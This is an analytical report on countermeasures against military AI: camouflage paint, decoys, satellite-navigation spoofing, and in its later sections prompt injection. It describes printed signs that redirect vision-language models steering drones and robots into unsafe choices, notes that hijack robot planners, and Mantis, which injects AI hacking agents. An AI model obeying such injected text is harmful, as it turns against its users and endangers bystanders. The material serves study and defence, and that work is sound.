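In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted with bold white patterns began circulating on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified two makes of truck, Ural and KAMAZ, and two patterns, zebra stripes and a swirling, leaf-like design. Ukraine was then expanding its attacks on supply routes far behind the front, partly with the Hornet, an American-made attack drone whose software can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or change.

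The paint's purpose is again an inference, though a stronger one than for the tyres. Pro-Russian bloggers described it as an attempt to confuse the guidance of Ukrainian drones, and outside experts agreed. In Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told Radio Free Europe that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) summarises remarks by Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who explained that Russian vehicles often share the same camouflage and markings. A model trained on pictures of these vehicles learns those features along with the vehicles' shape, and may do worse when the features are missing.

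Many reports call the pattern "dazzle", after the geometric designs that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, but the resemblance is mostly visual. Wilkinson's designs made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's speed and heading, which the crew needed to aim a torpedo, though the crew could still see that it was a ship. A drone's software can correct its course all the way to the target, so a wrong first estimate of a truck's heading matters little. The stripes instead have to prevent the software from recognising the truck.

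There is no published evidence that Ukrainian drones hit painted trucks less often than plain ones. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised that the paint would not stop his drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, gave no figures and spoke on 3 June, only days after the first photographs. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the paint also doubted that it would work against modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. His doubt counts for slightly more because it goes against his own side, but he had no data either. The title of UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) presents the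 effect as established, but Humphreys, who works there, explains only why the paint should confuse a model and reports no test.

Pictures of burnt-out zebra-striped trucks cannot show whether the paint works, because they leave out the painted trucks that got through. A proper comparison would need many painted and plain trucks on the same roads, facing the same drones. If drones hit 60% of the plain trucks they came across and 50% of the painted ones, showing that difference reliably would take nearly 400 trucks of each kind by the usual statistical standards.

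In experiments on cars, the computed pattern on the wrapped Peugeot had little effect on newer detectors, and stripes that weren't computed would presumably have even less. But those detectors were trained on everyday photographs of cars in every colour. Stripes could have more effect if all the Ural trucks in a military detector's training pictures were dark green. That would depend on whether the developers altered the colours in those pictures, which is a common precaution.

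### What the paint gives away

Newdick points out that stripes painted to confuse software also make trucks far more conspicuous to people, so they make sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the trucks, even through a drone's camera. That is a serious limitation. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told Radio Free Europe that a human always authorises strikes. In July, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) still described battlefield drones as flown by remote operators.

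How much this costs the adversary depends on who does the searching. Suppose the paint lowers the software's chance of finding a truck by 20 percentage points and raises a human observer's chance by 10. If software does a share q of the searching and people do the rest, the paint helps when

20q > 10(1 − q)

which means that software has to do more than a third of the searching. The numbers are invented, but the principle is general: the same stripes can endanger a truck near the front, where people watch the video, and protect it on a distant road where drones search alone. A person who only approves or rejects what the software has found does not count as a searcher here.

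The paint is probably of little use after the search. Once an operator has marked the truck, the drone's tracker can follow it without identifying it. A bold pattern may even make tracking easier by providing more contrast.

Stripes can also help a drone find its targets. Newdick notes that the deployer could train a drone to hunt for them and treat every match as hostile, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. This would work only until the paint changed, and it could endanger civilians. Branka Marijan of the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares warned in the France 24 report that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

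The paint may not affect other sensors at all. Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect an engine's heat rather than a pattern. Marijan expects the paint to offer very little protection if a drone relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, is less certain, because paint can change how much heat a vehicle gives off, and an army can combine it with thermal camouflage. The Marines' box had a similar weakness, since a microphone or anyone within earshot could have detected the giggling inside it.

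In June, Russia was also disguising supply trucks as civilian vehicles, UNITED24 Media reported. Stripes make a truck look unlike anything in the model's training data, whereas this disguise makes it look like something the model has learned not to target, and it also fools people. The change isn't good evidence that the stripes worked poorly, because it coincided with restrictions on Russian freight traffic through the occupied part of the Kherson region, as noted by Krymskyi Veter, a project that monitors Crimea.

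### Dummy launchers and mannequins

Decoys must attract attention to work. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog, a Russian mobile launcher, that Russian troops had left in view, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published in December 2026. The brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, said that real firing positions are often close to such dummies. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the source, and the first weapon they find may be the dummy. In another case, Russian troops camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank was much better hidden nearby.

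In both cases, the false positive is meant to produce a false negative, because operators who believe they have found the gun stop looking for it. Falin was describing human operators, and software might behave differently. A detector marks every object that scores above its threshold, and finding a dummy does not make it less likely to mark the real launcher beside it. But an attack drone can strike only once. If its software picks the target with the highest score, it will choose an exposed dummy over a hidden launcher.

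Evidence about the mannequins is weaker. The headline of Miller (2026), *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, attributes them to Russia, but the summary warns that "Russian AI systems" could mistake a mannequin for a soldier. The article therefore leaves unclear whose AI is at risk, and the warning describes a possible error rather than an observed one.

Cheap dummies may also work less well as sensors improve. Russia has painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones, but a painted outline has no height or warm engines. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone. He expected advanced algorithms to discount crude decoys immediately, so a decoy would have to imitate a real aircraft's signals and daily routine as well as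 its shape. That makes decoys more expensive, which weakens their main advantage, their low price.

### Decoy drones and the cost exchange

Russia has sent unarmed drones, mainly the Gerbera and the Parodiya, alongside its armed Shaheds since 2024. They look enough like Shaheds on radar that defenders treat them as a threat. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that these decoys made up half of the drones launched at Ukraine. They are meant to use up interceptors, which they do whether a person or a model mistakes them for armed drones.

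Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys. He discloses this commercial interest. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench when his side did not know whether it still held it. Within two minutes, Russian soldiers came out to check, which revealed that they had taken the trench. The call drew a reaction from people, but he describes the effect of decoys on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a model trained on confirmed examples to recognise decoys like those in its training data.

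He puts the price of a decoy drone at less than $10,000, a Western surface-to-air missile at between several hundred thousand and several million dollars, and the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500. For a rough calculation, the table uses the full $10,000 for the decoy and $500,000 for the missile.

| Defender's response to one decoy | Defender spends | Spending per dollar of decoy |
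|---|---|---|
| One missile | $500,000 | $50.00 |
| Four Stings | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| One Sting | $2,500 | $0.25 |
| None | $0 | $0.00 |

In money alone, the decoy stops paying when the defender needs fewer than four Stings to bring it down, or in other words when each Sting has a better than one in four chance of hitting. If the decoy really costs $5,000, the limit falls to two Stings. The defender must also avoid using missiles almost entirely. If it fires a missile at a share m of the decoys and a single Sting at each of the others, the decoys still pay as long as

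500,000m + 2,500(1 − m) > 10,000

which holds when m is above about 1.5%. One missile for every 66 decoys is enough to keep the exchange in the attacker's favour.

Cheap interceptors also make it less important to tell a decoy from a Shahed. If half the incoming drones are armed and the defender cannot tell which, firing is worthwhile when an armed drone would do damage worth more than twice the price of the shot. That threshold is $1 million for the missile and $5,000 for a Sting. Nearly every armed drone that reaches its target does more than $5,000 of damage, so a defender with enough Stings can shoot at everything.

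The difficulty is having enough interceptors. Suppose 50 armed drones attack a city that has 60 interceptors ready. If every interceptor hits, no drone gets through. If the attacker adds 50 decoys that nobody can tell apart from the armed drones, the 60 interceptors will on average stop 30 armed drones and 30 decoys, and 20 armed drones will reach the city. Each decoy costs four times as much as a Sting interceptor, but for a total of $500,000 the decoys have let 20 armed drones through. The defender could have prevented this with 40 more Stings, for $100,000, if it had the crews to launch them that night.

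## Spoofing of navigation and sensor signals

An adversary can deceive a weapon by radio as well as with physical objects such as dummies, decoy drones and paint. Jamming drowns a genuine signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one that the receiver accepts. A jammed navigation receiver usually stops giving a position, but a spoofed receiver keeps giving a wrong one. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline trade association IATA, rates spoofing as the greater danger to aircraft because pilots notice jamming almost at once, whereas a false position can appear without warning.

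### Spoofing, hacking and adversarial examples

Spoofing feeds a system false data through a channel it is designed to use, whereas hacking involves breaking in to change its software or give it orders. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Kwik distinguishes an adversary who overrides a drone's controls, and so takes on legal responsibility for it, from one who merely influences its behavior. A spoofed drone still carries out its deployer's instructions, but with a false reading of its location.

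Spoofing differs from an adversarial example in what it deceives. A spoofed signal would deceive any receiver of the same type, while an adversarial example deceives only a learned model. Zhang and colleagues made a recording that falls clearly on one side of this line. They recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered it so that a speech recognition model transcribed it as "continue forward", although a person could hear no difference. A forged radio message with the words "continue forward" would have deceived the person as well. (The altered recording was also fragile. When the team sent it over a real radio, static made both it and the original impossible to transcribe.)

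An ordinary satellite-navigation receiver has no learned model, so retraining cannot protect it from spoofing. Spoofing is less selective than an adversarial patch, because a false navigation signal can mislead every compatible receiver within range, including those on airliners and ships.

### How a false position misleads a drone

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission. The receiver works out how far away the satellite is from the signal's travel time:

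ρᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light, and b is the receiver's clock error. The receiver must solve for three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. The equations don't depend on who sent the signals. If false signals give a consistent set of distances for some other point, the receiver computes that point, and the fit is as good as usual. False signals can also shift the computed time. Genuine signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so they are easy to override. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but cheap drones usually rely on the open civilian ones.

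An autopilot steers a drone until its computed position matches the destination. If spoofing puts the computed position five kilometres east of the true one, the drone ends up five kilometres west of its destination. An autonomous drone sent to destroy any truck in a military area may therefore recognise trucks perfectly and still hit one in a nearby town.

A drone also has inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal. They can reveal a sudden jump in the satellite-derived position, but they can't replace satellite navigation for long because their errors accumulate. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½at² after time t. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimated position is off by 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. On a long flight, the drone needs an outside reference,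 which a camera can provide.

### Stray drones around the Baltic

Long-range drones have repeatedly flown into countries that were not their intended targets. In a Latvian case reported in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026), a Ukrainian official said that Russia was spoofing Ukraine's drones and diverting them from targets in Russia to the Baltic states. Latvia described another drone over its territory as a "result of Russian electronic warfare", according to *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* (CBS News, 2026). Electronic warfare means disrupting or deceiving an opponent's use of radio, and it includes both jamming and spoofing.

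The incidents continued in November, when NATO scrambled jets after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

Spoofing is a plausible explanation, but a drone can also drift across a border because jamming has cut off its satellite signal or because it has a technical fault. Ukraine has an obvious reason to blame Russia for damage done by Ukrainian drones, and Latvia is an ally of Ukraine. Even if Russia did spoof the drones, it may only have wanted to make them miss their targets. Sending them to a particular depot in Latvia would take far more control.

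### Effects on aircraft and ships

The most consistent figures on aviation come from data that airliners record automatically. IATA counted 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Jamming causes signal loss, but a spoofed receiver may record none. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

Figures on spoofing depend mainly on reports from crews. Reports to IATA of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during the approach to landing. It adds an estimate that the true total is 50 times higher, or about 300,000, which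 would make the reported number a poor measure of the scale. Trends in reports may also become misleading, because EASA guidance (2026) now lets airlines leave out jamming that did not affect safety but asks them to report every case of spoofing. This will make spoofing look like a larger share of the problem.

EASA also looks for spoofing in the positions that aircraft broadcast. If two successive positions imply an impossible speed, at least one is probably false. The agency's list for the week to 25 November 2026 contained 43 affected regions of airspace, from Ankara to Yangon, and marked six for spoofing. The speed test catches only abrupt jumps in position, so the true number is probably higher.

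A false position can set off the system that warns pilots of high ground. EASA lists cases in which crews responded to such a false alarm by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. The system can also fail to warn pilots when the ground is close. According to IATA data, some receivers take more than half an hour to recover after the interference.

Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA, stresses that affected aircraft stay fully controllable and that the main effect is more work and uncertainty for the crew. In its review of 2024, IATA (2025) attributed no accident in the Middle East and North Africa to interference. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to satellite navigation, asserts that interference has already killed people. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since IATA's accident figures exclude the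 downing of an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft in a conflict zone in December 2024.

Ships have fared worse. The Royal Institute of Navigation, a British learned society, surveyed captains, officers and other maritime staff, and 212 of the 271 respondents had experienced interference. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports that 51% had seen it disrupt radar and 29% radios, neither of which needs satellite navigation for its basic job. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) reproduces the institute's explanation that manufacturers have built satellite receivers into equipment that could work without them, so a captain can't simply switch to older methods. Because people who have experienced interference are more likely to answer such a survey, it doesn't show how common interference is across all shipping, but it is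 better evidence of how interference makes equipment fail.

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025, without injuries. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports a vessel-tracking company's finding and calls the cause "jamming", but it describes fake signals that gave the crew a false position, which is spoofing. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* more cautiously describes spoofing as suspected. Accounts of a collision between the tankers *Adalynn* and *Front Eagle* differ in the same way. RNT Foundation's *Governments Start Asking Shipping The Uncomfortable Questions On GNSS Spoofing* (2026) attributes the collision to spoofing, while GeoGarage (2026) lists it only as linked to interference. A tracking company can show that a ship's reported position was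 false, but showing that this caused the accident also requires knowing what the crew saw and did, which is a matter for an official investigation.

IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Some of these forces are trying to protect bases and cities from drones and guided weapons, but the interference also affects airliners and tankers that are not its targets.

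### Does electronic warfare drive autonomy?

Many people who write about drones see jamming and spoofing as a cause of autonomy, because unreliable radio gives designers a reason to have drones navigate and find targets with an on-board camera. Newdick notes that AI makes cheap drones more resistant to electronic warfare and can free them from needing a constant radio link to a pilot. But a drone that relies on its camera is vulnerable to anything that deceives its vision model, so successful jamming or spoofing can create an opening for another countermeasure.

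When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, terminal guidance software can finish the attack. Patches, paint and dummies are meant to deceive that software. When jamming or spoofing disables satellite navigation, different software can locate the drone by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. This software would be much harder to deceive, because an adversary would have to change the appearance of a landscape rather than a truck. The claim that electronic warfare creates opportunities for attacks on a drone's vision software is therefore stronger for jammed control links than for spoofed navigation.

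Terminal guidance is the best evidence for the claim because it solves the problem that jamming creates. The resulting autonomy can be limited, however, because a person still chooses the target.

Designers have also responded to jamming in ways that need no vision model. Both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in full control. The RNT Foundation points to growing interest in navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. Besides jamming, armies want autonomy so that one operator can handle many drones, and so that drones can hunt moving trucks far behind the front, where a radio link is difficult to hold even without jamming. Missiles guided by image matching also predate the current war.

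Electronic warfare has probably sped up the move to on-board vision, especially for the last stretch of flight, but it is one of several causes. A comparison between forces that faced heavy jamming and similar forces that did not would be stronger evidence. The Baltic incidents suggest that the move is far from complete, because if spoofing did divert those drones, they were still relying on satellite navigation in 2026.

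### RAND's radar simulation of 2022

AI interprets images from radar as well as cameras. Imaging radar builds a picture from the echoes of its own pulses and works at night, but reading the pictures takes a trained analyst, so there is good reason to automate the job. Zhang and colleagues tested patches on camera images and also examined whether automating radar analysis gives an adversary a new weakness to exploit.

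They trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar scenes and measured its performance in mean average precision. To calculate this for one type of vehicle, researchers rank all the detector's reports from most to least confident and work down the list. At each step, precision p is the share of reports so far that are correct, and recall r is the share of the real vehicles found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of one against the other:

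AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

The mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all ten types. A detector that found every vehicle and ranked no false report above a correct one would score 100%. In its test, RAND counted a report as correct only if the box was accurate and the type was right.

Simulated bright reflectors on the vehicles cut the detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining restored it to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, so the drop came from the vehicles' changed appearance, not a general disturbance of the model.

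Zhang and colleagues conclude that, apart from attacks on the digital data, AI adds no weakness to imaging radar that an adversary would exploit in practice. They argue that the deployer can retrain the model to cope with small reflectors, which are also easy to notice because they are so bright. Large reflectors or false echoes might still succeed, but they would also fool a human analyst, so that weakness is in the radar itself and predates the AI.

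This argument depends on how quickly the deployer reacts, because even a temporary weakness can matter in a battle that lasts a day. A cheap device cut the detector's score by nearly half until the detector was retrained. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a response to an attack takes days to weeks and distributing new software takes hours, but that the time needed to notice the attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. They draw the same lesson from the radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that recognised a defeated system sooner and replaced it faster had the advantage.

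The experiment was also a narrow one, a simulation that tested the retrained detector on the same kind of reflector used to retrain it. The study considered only attempts to hide vehicles, so its conclusion does not cover attempts to make the detector report vehicles that aren't there, which it left for later work.

### False messages in drone swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by exchanging messages, often without a central controller. Newdick expects AI to make cheap drones easier to use in swarms. The software that lets a drone operate without a radio link to its operator may thus make it dependent on radio links to other drones.

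Kwik describes an attack in which intruder units join a swarm and send its members false messages. In a surveillance swarm, these messages could lead to entirely wrong decisions about what to attack. This is spoofing rather than an adversarial example because a false message can mislead any member that accepts it, even one that doesn't use a learned model. Kwik presents the attack as a future possibility, and published work on it is mostly theoretical.

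A simple model shows how one intruder could affect a whole group. Suppose ten drones estimate where a target is, and in each round every honest drone replaces its estimate with the average of all ten. Nine start with the correct position, while the intruder always reports a point 100 metres away. After k rounds, the honest drones are wrong by

100 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) metres

which is 10 metres after one round, 52 after seven and eventually close to 100. If the drones used the median instead of the average, the same intruder would have no effect at all.

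Kwik's main worry is that neither the deployer nor the adversary might be able to predict how a decentralised swarm would respond to false messages, because its behaviour emerges from many small interactions. This is plausible for a large swarm with complicated rules, but anyone who knows the averaging drones' rule can predict what they will do. The deployer knows the rule and can test the swarm against false messages in advance, whereas the adversary usually has to guess. The adversary also has to get the swarm to accept the messages, which cryptographic authentication is designed to prevent.

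## Prompt injection against systems built on language models

Prompt injection is text, sometimes inside an image, that a language model follows as if its user had written it. It gives a machine wrong orders, rather than wrong information as a false message in a drone swarm does. It can affect only systems that contain a language model, and the evidence about it comes from laboratories, simulators and AI companies' own tests.

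### Why models confuse instructions and data

A language model works on one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an analyst asks for a summary of a captured letter, the software joins the developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the letter into a single sequence. The model then computes

p(next token | instructions, request, letter)

which is the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Markers can show where the letter begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow the developer than the letter, but this is only a learned tendency. No separate mechanism stops the words of the letter from acting as instructions.

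A summary has to depend on the letter it summarises, so developers can't fix this by preventing the letter from influencing the answer. If the letter contains a request for more ammunition, a good summary mentions it. The model has to report the request without acting on it, even though the same words could lead to either response.

Databases have a similar problem, SQL injection, with a much better remedy. An attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the command in advance, so the database treats whatever comes from the form purely as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard. He thinks developers may never be able to rule injection out, and calls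 the models "inherently confusable". He advises them to limit the damage a deceived model can do, and to avoid using language models where the remaining risk is too high. His argument is about what developers can guarantee, so it leaves open how rare successful injections might become.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, distinguish two kinds of injection. In direct injection, the adversary enters text into the system, for instance through a chat window. In indirect injection, the adversary puts the text in a web page, file or other source that the system will later process. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the recruiter's software approves it. The recruiter, who uses the software, doesn't know that anyone else has given it instructions.

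Smith and Ingram define jailbreaking as manipulating a model into bypassing its built-in safeguards. Users usually do this to get something the developer has forbidden. Prompt injection can cause harm without making the model do anything forbidden. Recruitment software routinely approves candidates, for example, and the harm comes from approving one on the candidate's own instructions. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can therefore still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

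An enemy can rarely type into a military system, so indirect injection matters more in war. It also seems to be harder to resist. In OpenAI's tests, its GPT-5.6 model had low failure rates for direct injection but higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### Which military systems injection can reach

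Most target recognition in the field uses detectors, which cannot follow instructions. A detector processes words painted on a truck only as texture. According to published accounts, the software in attack drones such as the Hornet detects and tracks targets.

The best-known military uses of language models are for desk work. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Outsiders cannot tell from such announcements which intelligence tools contain a language model or whether those tools take in text written by an enemy.

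Some designs combine both kinds of model. CloudTrack, a research system for drones, first uses a detector to find objects of the right general type, such as cars. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text, then checks each object against a written description. A weapon built to find one particular vehicle could work the same way, and its second stage would be vulnerable to prompt injection.

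### Signs that redirect robots and drones

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether visible signs could redirect machines steered by a vision-language model. They used a search program to design signs in ordinary language and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5. The US Air Force's research office funded part of the work.

In the first task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In the second, CloudTrack had to find a particular police car. In the third, a self-driving system had to choose a manoeuvre based on street photographs, some of which showed pedestrians crossing. The table gives the share of images for which the model produced the answer the adversary wanted, first without a sign and then with one. The team designed the signs without using any of these images.

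| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |

InternVL2.5 gave the adversary's preferred answer in a third of the driving images even without a sign, so the signs account for only about 18 percentage points of the attack's 51% success rate. For GPT-4o, the signs account for nearly all of the success rate. In a separate simulation of a complete landing, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but chose the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs with a sign.

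The police car test is a borderline case of injection because the sign falsely identified a car as a police car, which is closer to a decoy than to an order. A person might believe the sign too, though probably not on a car that looks nothing like a police car.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with another vehicle in its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly directed the car to proceed in 4% of cases. The rate rose to 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

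Printing weakened these signs much less than it weakened the adversarial pattern on the Peugeot, probably because vision-language models have learned to read text in many fonts, lighting conditions and angles. But the robotic car was close to its signs, and distance should still be an obstacle, as it is for patches.

The team also assumed that the adversary had no access to the model's parameters but could query the model beforehand and knew the task and the developer's instructions. Having that knowledge is plausible when the target is a commercial robot that runs a public model, but much less so when it is a weapon.

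Simpler signs work less often. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 notes without tuning them by computer and placed printed copies on a table with plastic fruit and vegetables. Models planned from still photographs how a robot arm would sort the items into baskets, but no arm carried out the plans. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%.

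Each of these rates comes from 1,800 trials, but those trials covered only 180 combinations of note, table layout and command. The team ran each combination ten times with a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the repeats add little evidence. More detailed commands did not protect the robot. Gemini followed the notes in 21% of trials when the command named only a basket, and in 41% when it included the whole sorting rule.

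When a note succeeded, the model's written reasoning mentioned it in 99.9% of cases, so software that checks the reasoning could catch many such attacks. When a note failed, Gemini's reasoning tended to reject it explicitly, while GPT-4o's tended not to mention it. If GPT-4o resisted some attacks only because it failed to detect the note, a version with better image recognition and no other change could be easier to redirect.

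Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. A warning in the developer's instructions stopped between 75% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model, and a second verification step stopped between 85% and 100%. Masking all text in the picture stopped all of them. Masking would do little harm in a drone that hunts for trucks, since it has hardly any text to read. But it would also hide the word "press" on a journalist's vest and "ambulance" on the side of a van.

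### Injection against AI hacking agents

An AI hacking agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses to find and exploit weaknesses in other computers. The agent runs a command against the target computer, and the model uses the output to choose the next command. The target's owner controls that output and can put an injection in it. Here the network's defender is the adversary, and the hacker is the deployer because the hacker fields the AI.

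Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built a system called Mantis on this principle in 2024. It sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent breaks into one, which is good evidence of hostile intent, Mantis adds an injection to the reply and hides it from anyone watching the screen. The injection can send the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, where it wastes time and computing power. None of the agents tested there turned back. In its more aggressive mode, Mantis makes the agent give the defender access to its own computer. The team acknowledges that this raises legal and ethical problems, and that a careful hacker would isolate the agent's computer.

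Mantis worked more than 95% of the time in a test on three practice machines from the easiest grade. The team considered these the hardest case for the defence because an agent might break into the real system before investigating a decoy. However, the agents ran on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer models resist injection better.

Because of that improvement, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) no longer rely on injection in *Say Shibboleth*. Their decoys hold something useful to an agent, such as a password, and release it only after the agent has supplied some writing, such as a record of the changes it is making. Models differ in how they write, so the team used this writing, along with any model name the agent gave, to identify the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing. These traps identify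 the attacker's software, whereas Mantis tried to stop the attack.

Other recent defences also use little or no injection. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses ordinary fake files and services, plus a password that no legitimate user has reason to enter, so any attempt to use it reveals an intruder. The paper's stated reason for avoiding injection is that the defence then doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to prompts. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an earlier system by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues that protected all eleven of its practice machines, mostly without injection.

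Decoys can fail too, because attackers can learn to recognise them. In *Rouxii*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues report that an attacking agent given written advice on how to do this correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases, against 19% without the advice. Still, decoys have stayed effective longer than injections because, like dummy tanks, they offer what any attacker is looking for, while an injection depends on an error that the next model may not make.

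### How well current models resist

Anthropic publishes the most detailed public figures in its system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany each release. The card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, reports no successful injections in 129 tests of software that browses the web, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If those tests were a random sample of independent attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

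Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model is the company's most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so a model with a better injection score is not necessarily harder to deceive in every way. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, also has a section on injection, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

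Success rates depend heavily on how often the adversary can try. In an older Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two Gray Swan tests are not comparable, so the difference between their results does not measure progress. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. Without extra safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. With the safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

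If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, so some of the test's targets must have resisted repeated attacks while others failed early.

For Opus 5, a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an adversary who planted 1,000 documents would have a 74% chance that at least one would work. The older test suggests this estimate is too high. The adversary also seldom learns which documents failed, so can't easily improve them. David C recommends logging failed attempts because attackers usually have to refine an injection and may give themselves away while doing so. Someone holding up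 a sign to a passing drone gets very few attempts, whereas an intelligence service may collect thousands of enemy documents a day.

These figures also describe large models that run in data centres. A drone that has lost its radio link would have to run its model on board, and that model would probably be smaller. Smaller models are not necessarily easier to redirect. In the tests with signs and notes, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B were redirected less often than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is old by the standards of 2026, and a test with web pages does not show how Opus 5 would respond to a sign.

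### A planted document and an approved recommendation

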